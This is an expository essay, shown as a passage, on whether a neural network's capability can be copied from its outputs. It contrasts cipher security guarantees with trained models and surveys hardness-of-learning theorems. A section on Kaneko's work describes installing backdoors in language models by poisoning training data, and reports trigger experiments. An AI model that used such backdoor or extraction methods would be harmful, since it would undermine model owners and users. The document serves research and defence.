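# Can a neural network's capability be reconstructed from its outputs? Why trained models lack the hardness guarantees of ciphers

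## What does a cipher guarantee, and what would copying a model mean?

Model extraction means building an exact or approximate copy of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. It mainly concerns companies that sell the use of a model through an API, a service that returns outputs while the model stays on the provider's servers. Customers have query access, meaning they can choose any inputs and see the outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) write that neural networks are expensive to reproduce because a rival starting from scratch would have to gather training data, try out many configurations and pay for a final training run. A copy built from the model's outputs might avoid much of this expense.

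Cryptographers have long studied an attacker in almost the same position. A cipher is a function that uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses messages for the key holder to encrypt and can use earlier results to choose the next message. Carlini and colleagues point out that querying a neural network is much like this, with the network's learned numbers in place of the key. Many ciphers and networks also share a layered structure. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, so Carlini and colleagues would find it very surprising if networks withstood them too, since network designers never had the attack in mind. This is an argument from analogy, and its strength depends on what ciphers have that networks lack.

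### Weights, logits and tokens

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer of the formula multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds learned constants and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

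Take a small classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph its last layer produces three raw scores, the logits. Suppose one photograph yields 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for fox. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

which here gives 84.4% for dog, 11.4% for cat and 4.2% for fox.

A language model works the same way, but with a far larger set of labels, called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The service then usually samples the next token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

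Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn more from probabilities than from labels alone. For example, it can learn from the figures above that this dog looks more like a cat than like a fox, which the label "dog" does not show. Practitioners often strengthen this effect with a "temperature" T, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. With T = 2, the three probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, so the less likely labels count for more in training. A model's owner can use distillation to make a smaller version of the model, and an outsider with query access can follow the same procedure.

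### The four parts of a cipher's guarantee

Modern cryptographers begin with a formal definition of security. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the general form of such definitions: "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". For ciphers, cryptographers settled on the requirement that the adversary cannot compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext. The textbook describes students proposing much weaker requirements. Many propose that nobody should be able to find the key, but a scheme that ignored its key and output the plaintext would pass that test. Others propose that nobody should be able to find the plaintext, which would allow a scheme that reveals 90% of it. Cryptographers also specify the adversary's access (chosen plaintexts, for instance) and computing power, but they don't restrict its strategy.

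A cipher's designer specifies how to choose the key. In AES-128, a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, the key is a string of 128 random bits, so each of the 2^128 possible keys is equally likely. The attacker must not know the key, but everything else about the cipher may be public. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* traces this rule to Kerckhoffs, who suggested in 1883 that a key is all one can hope to keep secret in a cryptosystem.

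The next component is a hardness assumption, a precise statement that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. The statement is believed but not proved. Most constructions need such an assumption because proving them secure without one would settle open questions in complexity theory. Katz and Lindell insist on precision because other people can study an assumption and try to refute it only if they know exactly what is being assumed.

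The last part connects the scheme to the assumption. Often this is a reduction, a proof that anyone who can break the scheme could use the attack as a subroutine to solve the hard problem. Many encryption schemes, for example, are provably secure if pseudorandom functions exist. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones without the key, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Where no reduction exists, confidence in the scheme rests on a long public record of failed attacks.

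Very few cipher guarantees are unconditional. The main exception is the one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key. Every ciphertext is then equally likely whatever the message was, so no amount of computing helps the attacker. The key must be at least as long as the message, as the textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* notes. It can also be used only once, because anyone who sees a message together with its encryption can work out the key bits used for it.

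AES has no such proof, and no reduction either. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) explains that designers of such ciphers deliberately remove the mathematical structure a reduction would need, because an attacker could exploit it too. Confidence in AES comes from cryptanalysts' failure to find a practical attack since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2001. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) published the first key-recovery attack on full AES-128 in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*. It takes 2^126.1 steps, which is less than four times faster than trying every key. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attacks on AES-128 reduced from 10 rounds to 7 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts, far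 more than anyone could ever collect. Aumasson thinks it may matter more that the model found nothing stronger, and nothing at all against the full cipher.

Newer schemes show how a guarantee can fail. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of a stated problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It had passed two rounds of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in its lattice. According to Anthropic, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, stresses that the attack still takes exponential time and that larger keys would in theory repair the scheme, but would also make it less efficient, and efficiency was its selling point. Researchers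 broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, completely in an hour on a laptop.

The testing continues. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic released at the end of November 2026. One contains a new way for a quantum computer to attack two lattice-based standards, though it poses no immediate threat to them. The other three support the security of such systems. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, in the same week, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

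So a cipher's guarantee is conditional, and sometimes the condition turns out to be false. When that happens, people may be able to identify what failed. HAWK's designers had named the problem it depends on, so Green could explain at once why the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that relies on a different problem.

### A trained network lacks all four

Keeping weights on a server restricts access to them, but it doesn't define what counts as breaking that protection. To match a cipher's definition, a provider would have to say what kind of copy a customer cannot build with a given number of queries and amount of computing, then justify that claim for every strategy within those limits. Researchers have defined a successful copy in several ways, but they did so to measure attacks rather than to state guarantees.

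The weights are also a poor substitute for a random key. Training usually starts from random numbers but then adjusts them to fit the examples, and nobody can write down the distribution of the result. The copier also starts with a lot of relevant knowledge, since anyone can collect photographs of dogs and the methods for training a classifier are public. A customer who knows nothing about the animal classifier's weights can still predict most of its answers by looking at the photographs, whereas an attacker who knows everything about AES except the key has no idea what the next ciphertext will look like.

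No one has proposed a hardness assumption that covers ordinary trained networks, so a reduction cannot show that they are hard to copy. Theorists can construct special networks that are provably hard to copy under standard assumptions, but training does not follow those constructions. The other possible support is a long record of failed attacks, which AES has, but published attacks have recovered the weights of several small networks.

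These gaps arise because ciphers and models have different purposes. A ciphertext should be readable only with the key and tell an outsider nothing. A model's customer pays to learn something from the output, but may also be trying to copy the model, so the provider cannot use a key to separate customers from copiers. A classifier with pseudorandom answers would be very hard to copy but useless. A provider therefore cannot adopt the cipher designer's aim of making outputs look like noise. A useful model is not necessarily easy to copy, though, because an answer can be useful and still reveal little about how to produce the next one.

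### Five goals for a copier

Whether a copy succeeds depends on what the copier wants. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the possible goals from strictest to loosest in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The list below follows their order and adds capability reconstruction, which matters most for large general-purpose models.

- **Exact weights.** The copy has the same architecture as the animal classifier and the same number in every position. For ReLU networks nobody can achieve this from outputs alone. If one doubles all the numbers feeding into a neuron and halves the weights leading out of it, every photograph still receives the same scores. Reordering the neurons within a layer changes nothing either. The most that queries can reveal is a family of networks that all behave identically.
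- **Functional equivalence.** The copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, including images of pure static. Since computers round their numbers, Carlini and colleagues use a tolerant version: two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for x drawn from S. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the outputs differ by more than a hundredth on at most one input in a million.
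- **Fidelity.** The copy agrees with the original on inputs of some relevant kind, such as real animal photographs. The usual measure is the share of inputs on which both choose the same label. Mistakes count: if the original takes a certain husky for a fox, a faithful copy does so too. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the copy before trying it on the original.
- **Task accuracy.** The copy gives the correct label as often as the original does, or more often. Calling the husky a dog now counts in its favour.
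- **Capability reconstruction.** The copier obtains a model that performs the same tasks about as well, whether or not any weights or individual answers match. It may have a different architecture and may have learned partly from other data. For a language model this is often the natural goal, because many different programs solve the same problem and no single reply is the correct one.

Accuracy is the share of labels a model gets right, and fidelity is the share of a copy's labels that match the original's. Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right may make its ten mistakes on other photographs, in which case the two models disagree on 20. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) warn in their survey of the field, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, that equal accuracy can be a coincidence. They add that a copier can measure fidelity without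 knowing any correct answers, since the original's labels are the standard. High fidelity does guarantee similar accuracy, because two models can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. A copy with 95% fidelity on a set of photographs is therefore within five percentage points of the original's accuracy on them.

A copy that meets a strict goal therefore meets the looser ones too, but it can fail the strict goal and still meet a looser one. Two experiments by Jagielski and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In one, they gave the copier the details of the original's training and its exact training images, small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, then trained new models on the original's answers. With different random choices in training, the new models agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to cause errors and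 60.2% of random noise images. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%, because tiny variations in the processors' arithmetic remained. Even under these favourable conditions, copying by training fell far short of functional equivalence.

The same approach did much better on task accuracy. In the other experiment, the original scored 95.75% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The copier had the 50,000 training images without their labels and asked the original to label 4,000 of them. The copy also learned from the remaining unlabelled images and reached 93.29%. With only 250 queries, it reached 87.98%. These are small classifiers, and the copier already had suitable images, so the figures do not transfer directly to a large language model. But they show that proving the weights unrecoverable would not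 prove that the model's capability is protected. The students' first answer to Katz and Lindell had the same flaw, because a cipher can keep its key safe and still leak the message.

### Five levels of output detail

A copier's success also depends on what the service returns. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of output, shown here for the photograph of the dog.

| Level | What the customer sees |
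|---|---|
| Label only | dog |
| Label and score | dog 84.4% |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | dog 84.4%, cat 11.4% |
| All scores | dog 84.4%, cat 11.4%, fox 4.2% |
| Logits | dog 4, cat 2, fox 1 |

Researchers call the label-only case the hard-label setting. With two possible labels, it yields a single bit per query, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) note in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The raw-output setting is the other extreme, in which the customer receives every logit at high precision. Precise probabilities for every label give nearly as much information. They reveal the logits up to one unknown constant per query, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

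Less detailed outputs hamper some copiers far more than others. Recovering the weights depends on fine numerical differences between outputs, which labels hide, but a copier who wants task accuracy may lose little. Jagielski and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy with an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They used its answers on about 130,000 images to train a copy to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the copy's five best guesses. The copy scored 84.81% when the original returned all its probabilities and 85.00% when it returned only the top five. The same network trained on the dataset's own labels scored 83.50%.

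Sampled text from a language model does not fit neatly into any of the five levels. Each token is drawn at random and may not be the top-scoring one. But a customer can estimate the probabilities that the service does not display by repeating the same query many times and counting how often each token appears.

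## Can a neural network be provably hard to copy?

Under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can build a network around a secret key so that no efficient method can copy it, even approximately, from its answers to chosen queries, though ordinary training does not produce such networks.

### Why nobody can learn a pseudorandom function

Theorists treat copying as a learning problem. In the framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees inputs and outputs of an unknown function and must produce a hypothesis, a program that predicts the function on new inputs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the learner may fail with probability at most δ, and that when it succeeds, its hypothesis may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. In the most general version, the hypothesis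 can be any program that runs fast, so a hardness proof also rules out copies with a different architecture. Without the speed requirement, a copy could store a few hundred answers and search through every possible key each time someone used it.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, credit Valiant with the link between pseudorandom functions and learning from chosen queries. Suppose each function in a pseudorandom family has its own key, takes a d-bit input and returns one bit. If the key is random, no efficient learner can predict the function's output on a random new input with probability 1/2 + 1/poly(d), even after querying the function on inputs of its choice. Here poly(d) is any fixed power of d, and a learner is efficient if its running time and number of queries grow no faster than such a power.

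The proof turns a successful learner into a test for randomness. The tester can query an unknown function, which is either a pseudorandom function with a random key or a truly random function, where a separate coin toss decides each output.

1. The tester runs the learner, passing its queries to the box and the answers back.
2. When the learner has finished, the tester picks a new input at random and uses the learner's program to predict the output.
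3. The tester sends the same input to the box and compares the result with the prediction.
4. If they match, the tester guesses that the function is pseudorandom. Otherwise it guesses that the function is truly random.

If the box contains a pseudorandom function, the learner's prediction matches the box's output with probability at least 1/2 + 1/poly(d). If it contains a truly random function, the learner's q queries give no information about the other outputs, so the prediction matches with probability 1/2 unless the new input is one of the q already queried. The overall probability of a match is at most 1/2 + q/2^(d+1), and the last term shrinks exponentially as d grows. The tester can therefore tell the two cases apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

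For example, the first bit of each AES-128 ciphertext under a random 128-bit key is a function with a 128-bit input and a one-bit output. A copier who collects 2^40 answers, about a trillion, has seen one input in 2^88. A lookup table that stores those answers and guesses on all other inputs is right with probability 1/2 + 2^−89 for a random input.

Suppose someone has a learner that reaches 51% accuracy. The tester can try its program on 40,000 new inputs. The program would get about 20,000 right against a truly random function, with a standard deviation of 100, and about 20,400 right against AES. With a cut-off at 20,200, the tester would identify the function correctly about 98% of the time. That would be the kind of practical attack on AES that cryptanalysts have failed to find.

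The answers contain enough information to identify the key. Each one rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 140 answers would almost always leave only the correct one. But a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Only the amount of computing stops the copier, so the proof needs a hardness assumption.

### Building the function into a network

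A pseudorandom function is a circuit that works on bits, and a ReLU network can imitate such a circuit. Consider a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least t of its inputs are 1. If s is the sum of the inputs, two ReLU neurons are enough:

ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t).

This equals 0 when the whole number s is below t, and 1 otherwise. The gate computes OR when t = 1 and AND when t equals the number of inputs. Stacking such gates gives a network with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) for each layer of gates, and the key becomes part of the weights.

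A copier can send the network inputs that aren't bits, such as 0.5, and the network's output might reveal something about the key that the original function never would. The designer cannot simply round each input first, because rounding involves a sudden jump and a ReLU network's output changes continuously. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, solved this problem for random examples. Chen and colleagues call Daniely and Vardi's method a lift and extended it to chosen queries.

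The lift adds two small components for each input coordinate t, using a small width δ.

- **Soft rounding, N₁(t).** This is 0 below −δ and 1 above δ, with a straight line in between.
- **A penalty, N₂(t).** This is 1 when t is within δ of zero and 0 when t is more than 2δ away, again with straight lines in between.

If f is the pseudorandom function in network form, the lifted network computes

F(z) = ReLU( f(N₁(z)) − Σ N₂(z_j) ).

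Suppose there are three inputs and δ = 0.01. The point (1.3, −0.4, 0.7) rounds to the bits 101 and the penalty is 0, so the output is f(101). At (1.3, −0.4, 0.015) the bits are still 101 but the penalty is 0.5, so the output is 0.5 if f(101) = 1 and 0 otherwise. At (1.3, −0.4, 0.003) the soft rounding turns the third input into a fraction, but the penalty is 1 and f never exceeds 1, so the output is 0 whatever the value of f.

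The output always equals ReLU( f(sign(z)) − Σ N₂(z_j) ), where sign(z) turns positive numbers into 1 and all others into 0. Anyone with query access to the original function f could therefore compute F at any point by looking up f(sign(z)), subtracting the penalty and applying the ReLU. In-between queries thus reveal nothing that bit queries would not, and an efficient way to learn F would also be an efficient way to learn f. The designer must choose a δ small enough to make the penalty rare. If each input consists of 128 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve around zero) and δ = 0.00001, the penalty affects about 0.2% of inputs.

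The theorem of Chen and colleagues makes this general. Assume that ReLU networks with L hidden layers and size poly(d) can compute a family of pseudorandom functions from d bits to one bit. Then no efficient learner with query access to an unknown ReLU network f of size poly(d) with L + 2 hidden layers can produce a hypothesis h such that

E[(h(z) − f(z))²] ≤ 1/16,

where E is the average over inputs z with independent standard normal coordinates.

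A program that always answers 1/2 has an error of about 1/4. A program that reached 1/16 would get about three-quarters of the bits right after rounding, since each wrong bit adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squared errors. The theorem therefore rules out high fidelity on random inputs as well as exact copies. Because h can be any efficient program, it also rules out capability reconstruction for this artificial task.

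Chen and colleagues name two assumptions that provide suitable pseudorandom functions.

- **Decisional Diffie–Hellman.** Take a large group, such as certain numbers under multiplication modulo a prime, and an element g that generates it. The assumption is that someone who sees g^a and g^b, for secret random a and b, cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group. It gives pseudorandom functions with four layers of threshold gates, and so networks with six hidden layers that are hard to copy.
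- **Learning with Errors.** Choose a secret list w of n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list x and the value w·x + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these values from random numbers. Without the errors, a little more than n samples would usually reveal w by ordinary elimination. Under this assumption the hard networks have some constant number of hidden layers.

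These assumptions are needed mainly to keep the network shallow. A designer who accepts more layers can build the network from any pseudorandom function, so an efficient method of copying every network would break every pseudorandom function. It is an old open question whether three-layer threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions.

### Networks that are hard to copy exactly

A neural network can be infeasible to copy exactly even if it uses no cryptography. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that return 0 for almost every input. In such a network, three neurons for each of k pixels together produce a spike at one particular brightness and nothing at any other. A final neuron responds only if all k spikes occur together. Someone trying to copy the network who sees only zeros gets no hint of the right brightnesses and can only keep guessing.

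If each pixel has p possible values, extracting networks of this kind takes on the order of p^k queries, even when the service returns logits. Ordinary images have 256 brightness levels, so with k = 10, extracting a network 30 neurons wide takes about 256^10 queries, or roughly 10^24. Extra computing power does not reduce the number of queries required.

But the lock protects very little, because a program that always returns 0 agrees with it on all but one of the 2^80 settings of the ten pixels. That program is a near-perfect copy under the tolerant definition of functional equivalence. The network built from a pseudorandom function is much better protected, because it returns 1 on about half of its inputs and a copier cannot predict which ones.

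Jagielski and colleagues also show that checking an exact copy can be hard. Given the weights of two networks, deciding whether they always produce the same output is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also give efficient solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 and the target 9, the answer is yes, because 4 + 5 = 9. They construct two networks that differ only on inputs that encode a solution, so anyone who can tell whether the networks differ can solve the subset-sum problem. This doesn't prevent copying, because a copier might have a perfect copy without being able to prove it, and could still measure its fidelity on a sample of inputs.

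### Where shallow networks become hard to copy

Networks with only one hidden layer lack this protection. In 2021, Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka found an efficient algorithm that learns any such ReLU network from queries. It runs in time polynomial in all the relevant quantities and needs no special conditions on the weights.

Also in 2021, Amit Daniely and Elad Granot gave an exact polynomial-time algorithm for three-layer ReLU networks, which have two hidden layers. Any such algorithm needs conditions that exclude some of these networks, because the combination lock also has two layers of ReLU neurons. Nobody knows exactly where copying becomes hard in general between these results and the six-layer networks based on Diffie–Hellman. Practical methods for recovering weights also rely on conditions that rule out awkward cases.

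Shallower networks can be provably hard to copy if the copier cannot choose the inputs. Daniely and Vardi proved that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples if local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers to two. They relied on Learning with Rounding, a variant of Learning with Errors in which rounding w·x to a coarser scale replaces the random error. Their theorem has a weaker conclusion than the one about chosen queries, since it excludes only learners whose squared error falls to 1/poly(d). It also needs a stronger assumption than usual, that no algorithm solves Learning with Rounding in quasi-polynomial time, because an efficient learner would give such an algorithm.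 Quasi-polynomial time is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential, for example n^(log n). No one has shown that the version of Learning with Rounding they use is as hard as Learning with Errors, though researchers conjecture that this version is as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems.

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) show in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that networks with only one hidden layer can be hard to learn when a small amount of random noise is added to their outputs. They assume that even a quantum computer cannot efficiently estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor. Under that assumption, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than always guessing the average output. Chen, Klivans and Meka can learn one-hidden-layer networks from queries, but their copier both chooses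 the inputs and receives exact answers, so the comparison does not show which advantage matters more.

| Hidden layers | Copier's access | Can an efficient copier succeed? | Assumption | Result due to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen queries | Yes | None | Chen, Klivans and Meka |
| 1 | Random examples with small noise | No | Hardness of approximating shortest lattice vectors | Li and colleagues |
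| 2 | Random examples | No, for small enough error | Learning with Rounding | Chen and colleagues |
| 3 | Random examples | No | Local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| 6 | Chosen queries | No | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Chen and colleagues |
| Some constant number | Chosen queries | No | Learning with Errors | Chen and colleagues |

A "no" in the table means that no efficient method works for every network of that depth. Many individual networks may still be easy to learn.

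Chen and colleagues also proved a hardness result for two hidden layers that needs no assumption, but it applies only to statistical-query learners, which see noisy averages over the data, not individual examples. Their first proof used parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions is odd. Statistical-query learners need exponentially many averages to learn these functions, but anyone with individual examples can find the hidden set by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues found this proof "somewhat unconvincing" for that reason and gave a second one based on Learning with Rounding, which is believed to be hard for other methods too. This shows why cryptographers avoid restricting an adversary's strategy.

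### How firm are the assumptions?

The Diffie–Hellman assumption would fail against a large quantum computer. Shor's algorithm would let such a machine compute a from g^a, and it could then check whether a given element equals g^(ab). Nobody has yet built one large enough to do this for the group sizes used in practice.

The unpublished weaknesses behind the US agencies' recent warning have also raised doubts about whether the assumption holds against ordinary computers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses, but did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US National Security Agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, widely used for Diffie–Hellman, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure,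 because the agency had already recommended the same alternatives in earlier guidance. Even if Valsorda is right, a weakness in particular curves need not extend to the many other groups for which the assumption can be stated, such as numbers modulo a prime.

Learning with Errors has held up better, although a closely related problem has not. In plain Learning with Errors, every list x is random and independent of the others. Structured versions save space by deriving many lists from one. In a common version of Ring-LWE, for example, the list (5, 2, 7, 1) also yields (−1, 5, 2, 7), (−7, −1, 5, 2) and (−2, −7, −1, 5). An attacker can try to exploit this regularity.

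The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 exploits structure of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that the algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that these two problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. But CIRG estimates that using the algorithm to break even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

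The result does not extend to plain Learning with Errors. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems based on them. The theorem about chosen queries uses the plain problem, and the theorem about two hidden layers uses an unstructured form of Learning with Rounding, so the new algorithm does not affect either theorem.

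Another line of attack works on ordinary computers. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. CIRG notes that researchers have since used this result to develop slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written largely by ChatGPT, includes an extension to plain learning with errors but does not claim a practical attack.

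So far these advances are theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the underlying algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Slightly subexponential time is also much slower than polynomial or quasi-polynomial time. An attack that fast on plain Learning with Errors would therefore not contradict the theorems, which exclude only efficient copiers. However, anyone building such a network would have to choose larger parameters to reach a given level of security.

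## Why does that hardness not cover trained models?

The hardness theorems concern networks that a designer has built around a random key. Companies train their models on examples instead, and this suggests an argument that copying a trained model cannot be as hopeless as copying a pseudorandom function:

1. The theorems say nothing about networks without such a key, so they leave open whether trained models are hard to copy.
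2. A trained model's ability came from examples, so at least one procedure, the company's own, can learn that ability from examples.
3. An outsider can get examples by choosing inputs and paying for the model's answers.
4. The outsider can therefore train a model with similar abilities.

The conclusion is only that someone with roughly the data and computing power the company used could copy the model. Most copiers hope to use far less. The steps leading to that conclusion also have exceptions.

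### Training is a form of learning

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a precise version of step 2. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs. Suppose an attacker installs the rule by adding labelled examples to the training data, and the trained model then follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so anyone with the same number of examples could run the same procedure and expect the same error rates. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from labelled examples, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.

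The same reasoning applies to abilities that a company wants its model to have. If a model learns to recognise dogs from a million labelled photographs, then a million labelled photographs are enough to learn that ability. The designers of AES wrote the function down rather than learning it from ciphertexts, and the key holder computes it from the key.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. Under the secret rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model with 10,000 triggers among its examples. A defender with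 equally many labelled examples trained another model to recognise triggers, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position matters | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions matter | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker knew the hard rule and could label any list correctly, but still could not train a model to apply it. The models memorised most of their examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary gradient-based training fails on this rule, and other methods might succeed.

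A company's training procedure finds a model that is usually right, but chance partly determines which inputs it gets wrong, as the Fashion-MNIST experiment showed. Step 4 therefore supports claims about task accuracy and capability reconstruction, but not about high fidelity or functional equivalence.

### What an outsider may lack

Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender's examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's. An API customer can buy labels but has to supply the inputs, and finding the right inputs can be the hard part.

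Another of Kaneko's experiments shows how the number of examples needed can grow. The trigger was any text containing all of k secret strings. When the defender received correctly labelled examples, it needed about as many as the attacker for every k from 1 to 10. Kaneko then made the defender find its own examples, using a search method called Piccolo to guess likely triggers and reading the labels from the backdoored model's behaviour. The defender then needed no extra examples for one or two strings, but roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to get the error down to 5% within 10,000 examples. The defender could also inspect the model's weights, which an API customer cannot do. An ability that shows only on unusual inputs may therefore be hard to copy, even if it is easy to learn from the right examples.

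Private training data create a similar problem. In the Instagram experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the copier had none of the original's training pictures. The best copy, trained on all 1.3 million public ImageNet images as labelled by the original, had the right answer among its top five guesses 94.3% of the time. The same network scored 93.7% when trained on the dataset's own labels, and the original scored 97.2%. The copy gained something from the private pictures without seeing them, but remained about three points behind the original. Some of that gap may come from the copy's different architecture.

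In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so there may be no labelled dataset to match. Kaneko's proof still applies if the company computes the scores from labelled examples, as it can when it trains on people's preferences between answers. If anyone can compute the scores, for instance by running a program against public tests, a rival can repeat the training without querying the model. If the tests are private, the rival has only the finished answers, but these may be more useful than the scores because they show solutions that the original model had to find by trial and error.

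A model's outputs may also be useless for reconstructing its capability. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, imagine that Alice discovers a fast way to factor whole numbers and wants to sell software that uses it without revealing the method. Suppose she offers a service that takes the product of two large primes and returns the primes. Customers can make the same kind of example by multiplying two primes they choose, so a million of Alice's answers would teach them no more than a million of their own. No hardness assumption protects her, since a fast method exists and somebody else may find it, but her answers wouldn't help them much. If reinforcement learning led a model to a method like this, copying its final answers might not transfer the method.

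### Does a finished model make learning cheaper?

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves that distillation can need far less data than training from scratch. If every model in one class can be distilled into some model in a simpler class to any desired accuracy, then on the order of log(1/δ)/ε sample inputs are enough to reach error ε with failure probability δ, however complicated the two classes are. For ε = δ = 1%, that is several hundred inputs, up to a constant factor.

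This result assumes that the distiller has the original model's weights. The distiller therefore already knows the function and needs samples only to learn which inputs matter. The theorem also provides no efficient algorithm. It explains why a company can shrink its own model cheaply but does not show that an API customer can do the same.

Boix-Adserà gives an example in which the kind of access makes a difference. Suppose a network computes a decision tree of size s, a branching series of questions about d yes-or-no inputs. The best methods known in 2024 for recovering such a tree were:

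- **With the weights:** time polynomial in d and s for uniformly random inputs, if the network represents the tree's intermediate steps in a sufficiently simple way.
- **With queries:** time of about d² · s^(O(log log s)), also for uniformly random inputs.
- **With random examples:** time and data of d^(O(log s)), and the resulting tree may be much larger than the original.

Chosen queries help a copier more than random examples do here, but less than the weights would. This comparison is based on the best known methods, and faster ones may exist. No comparable theory exists for large trained models, so only experiments can show how much work a copier saves.

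### Random weights and natural data

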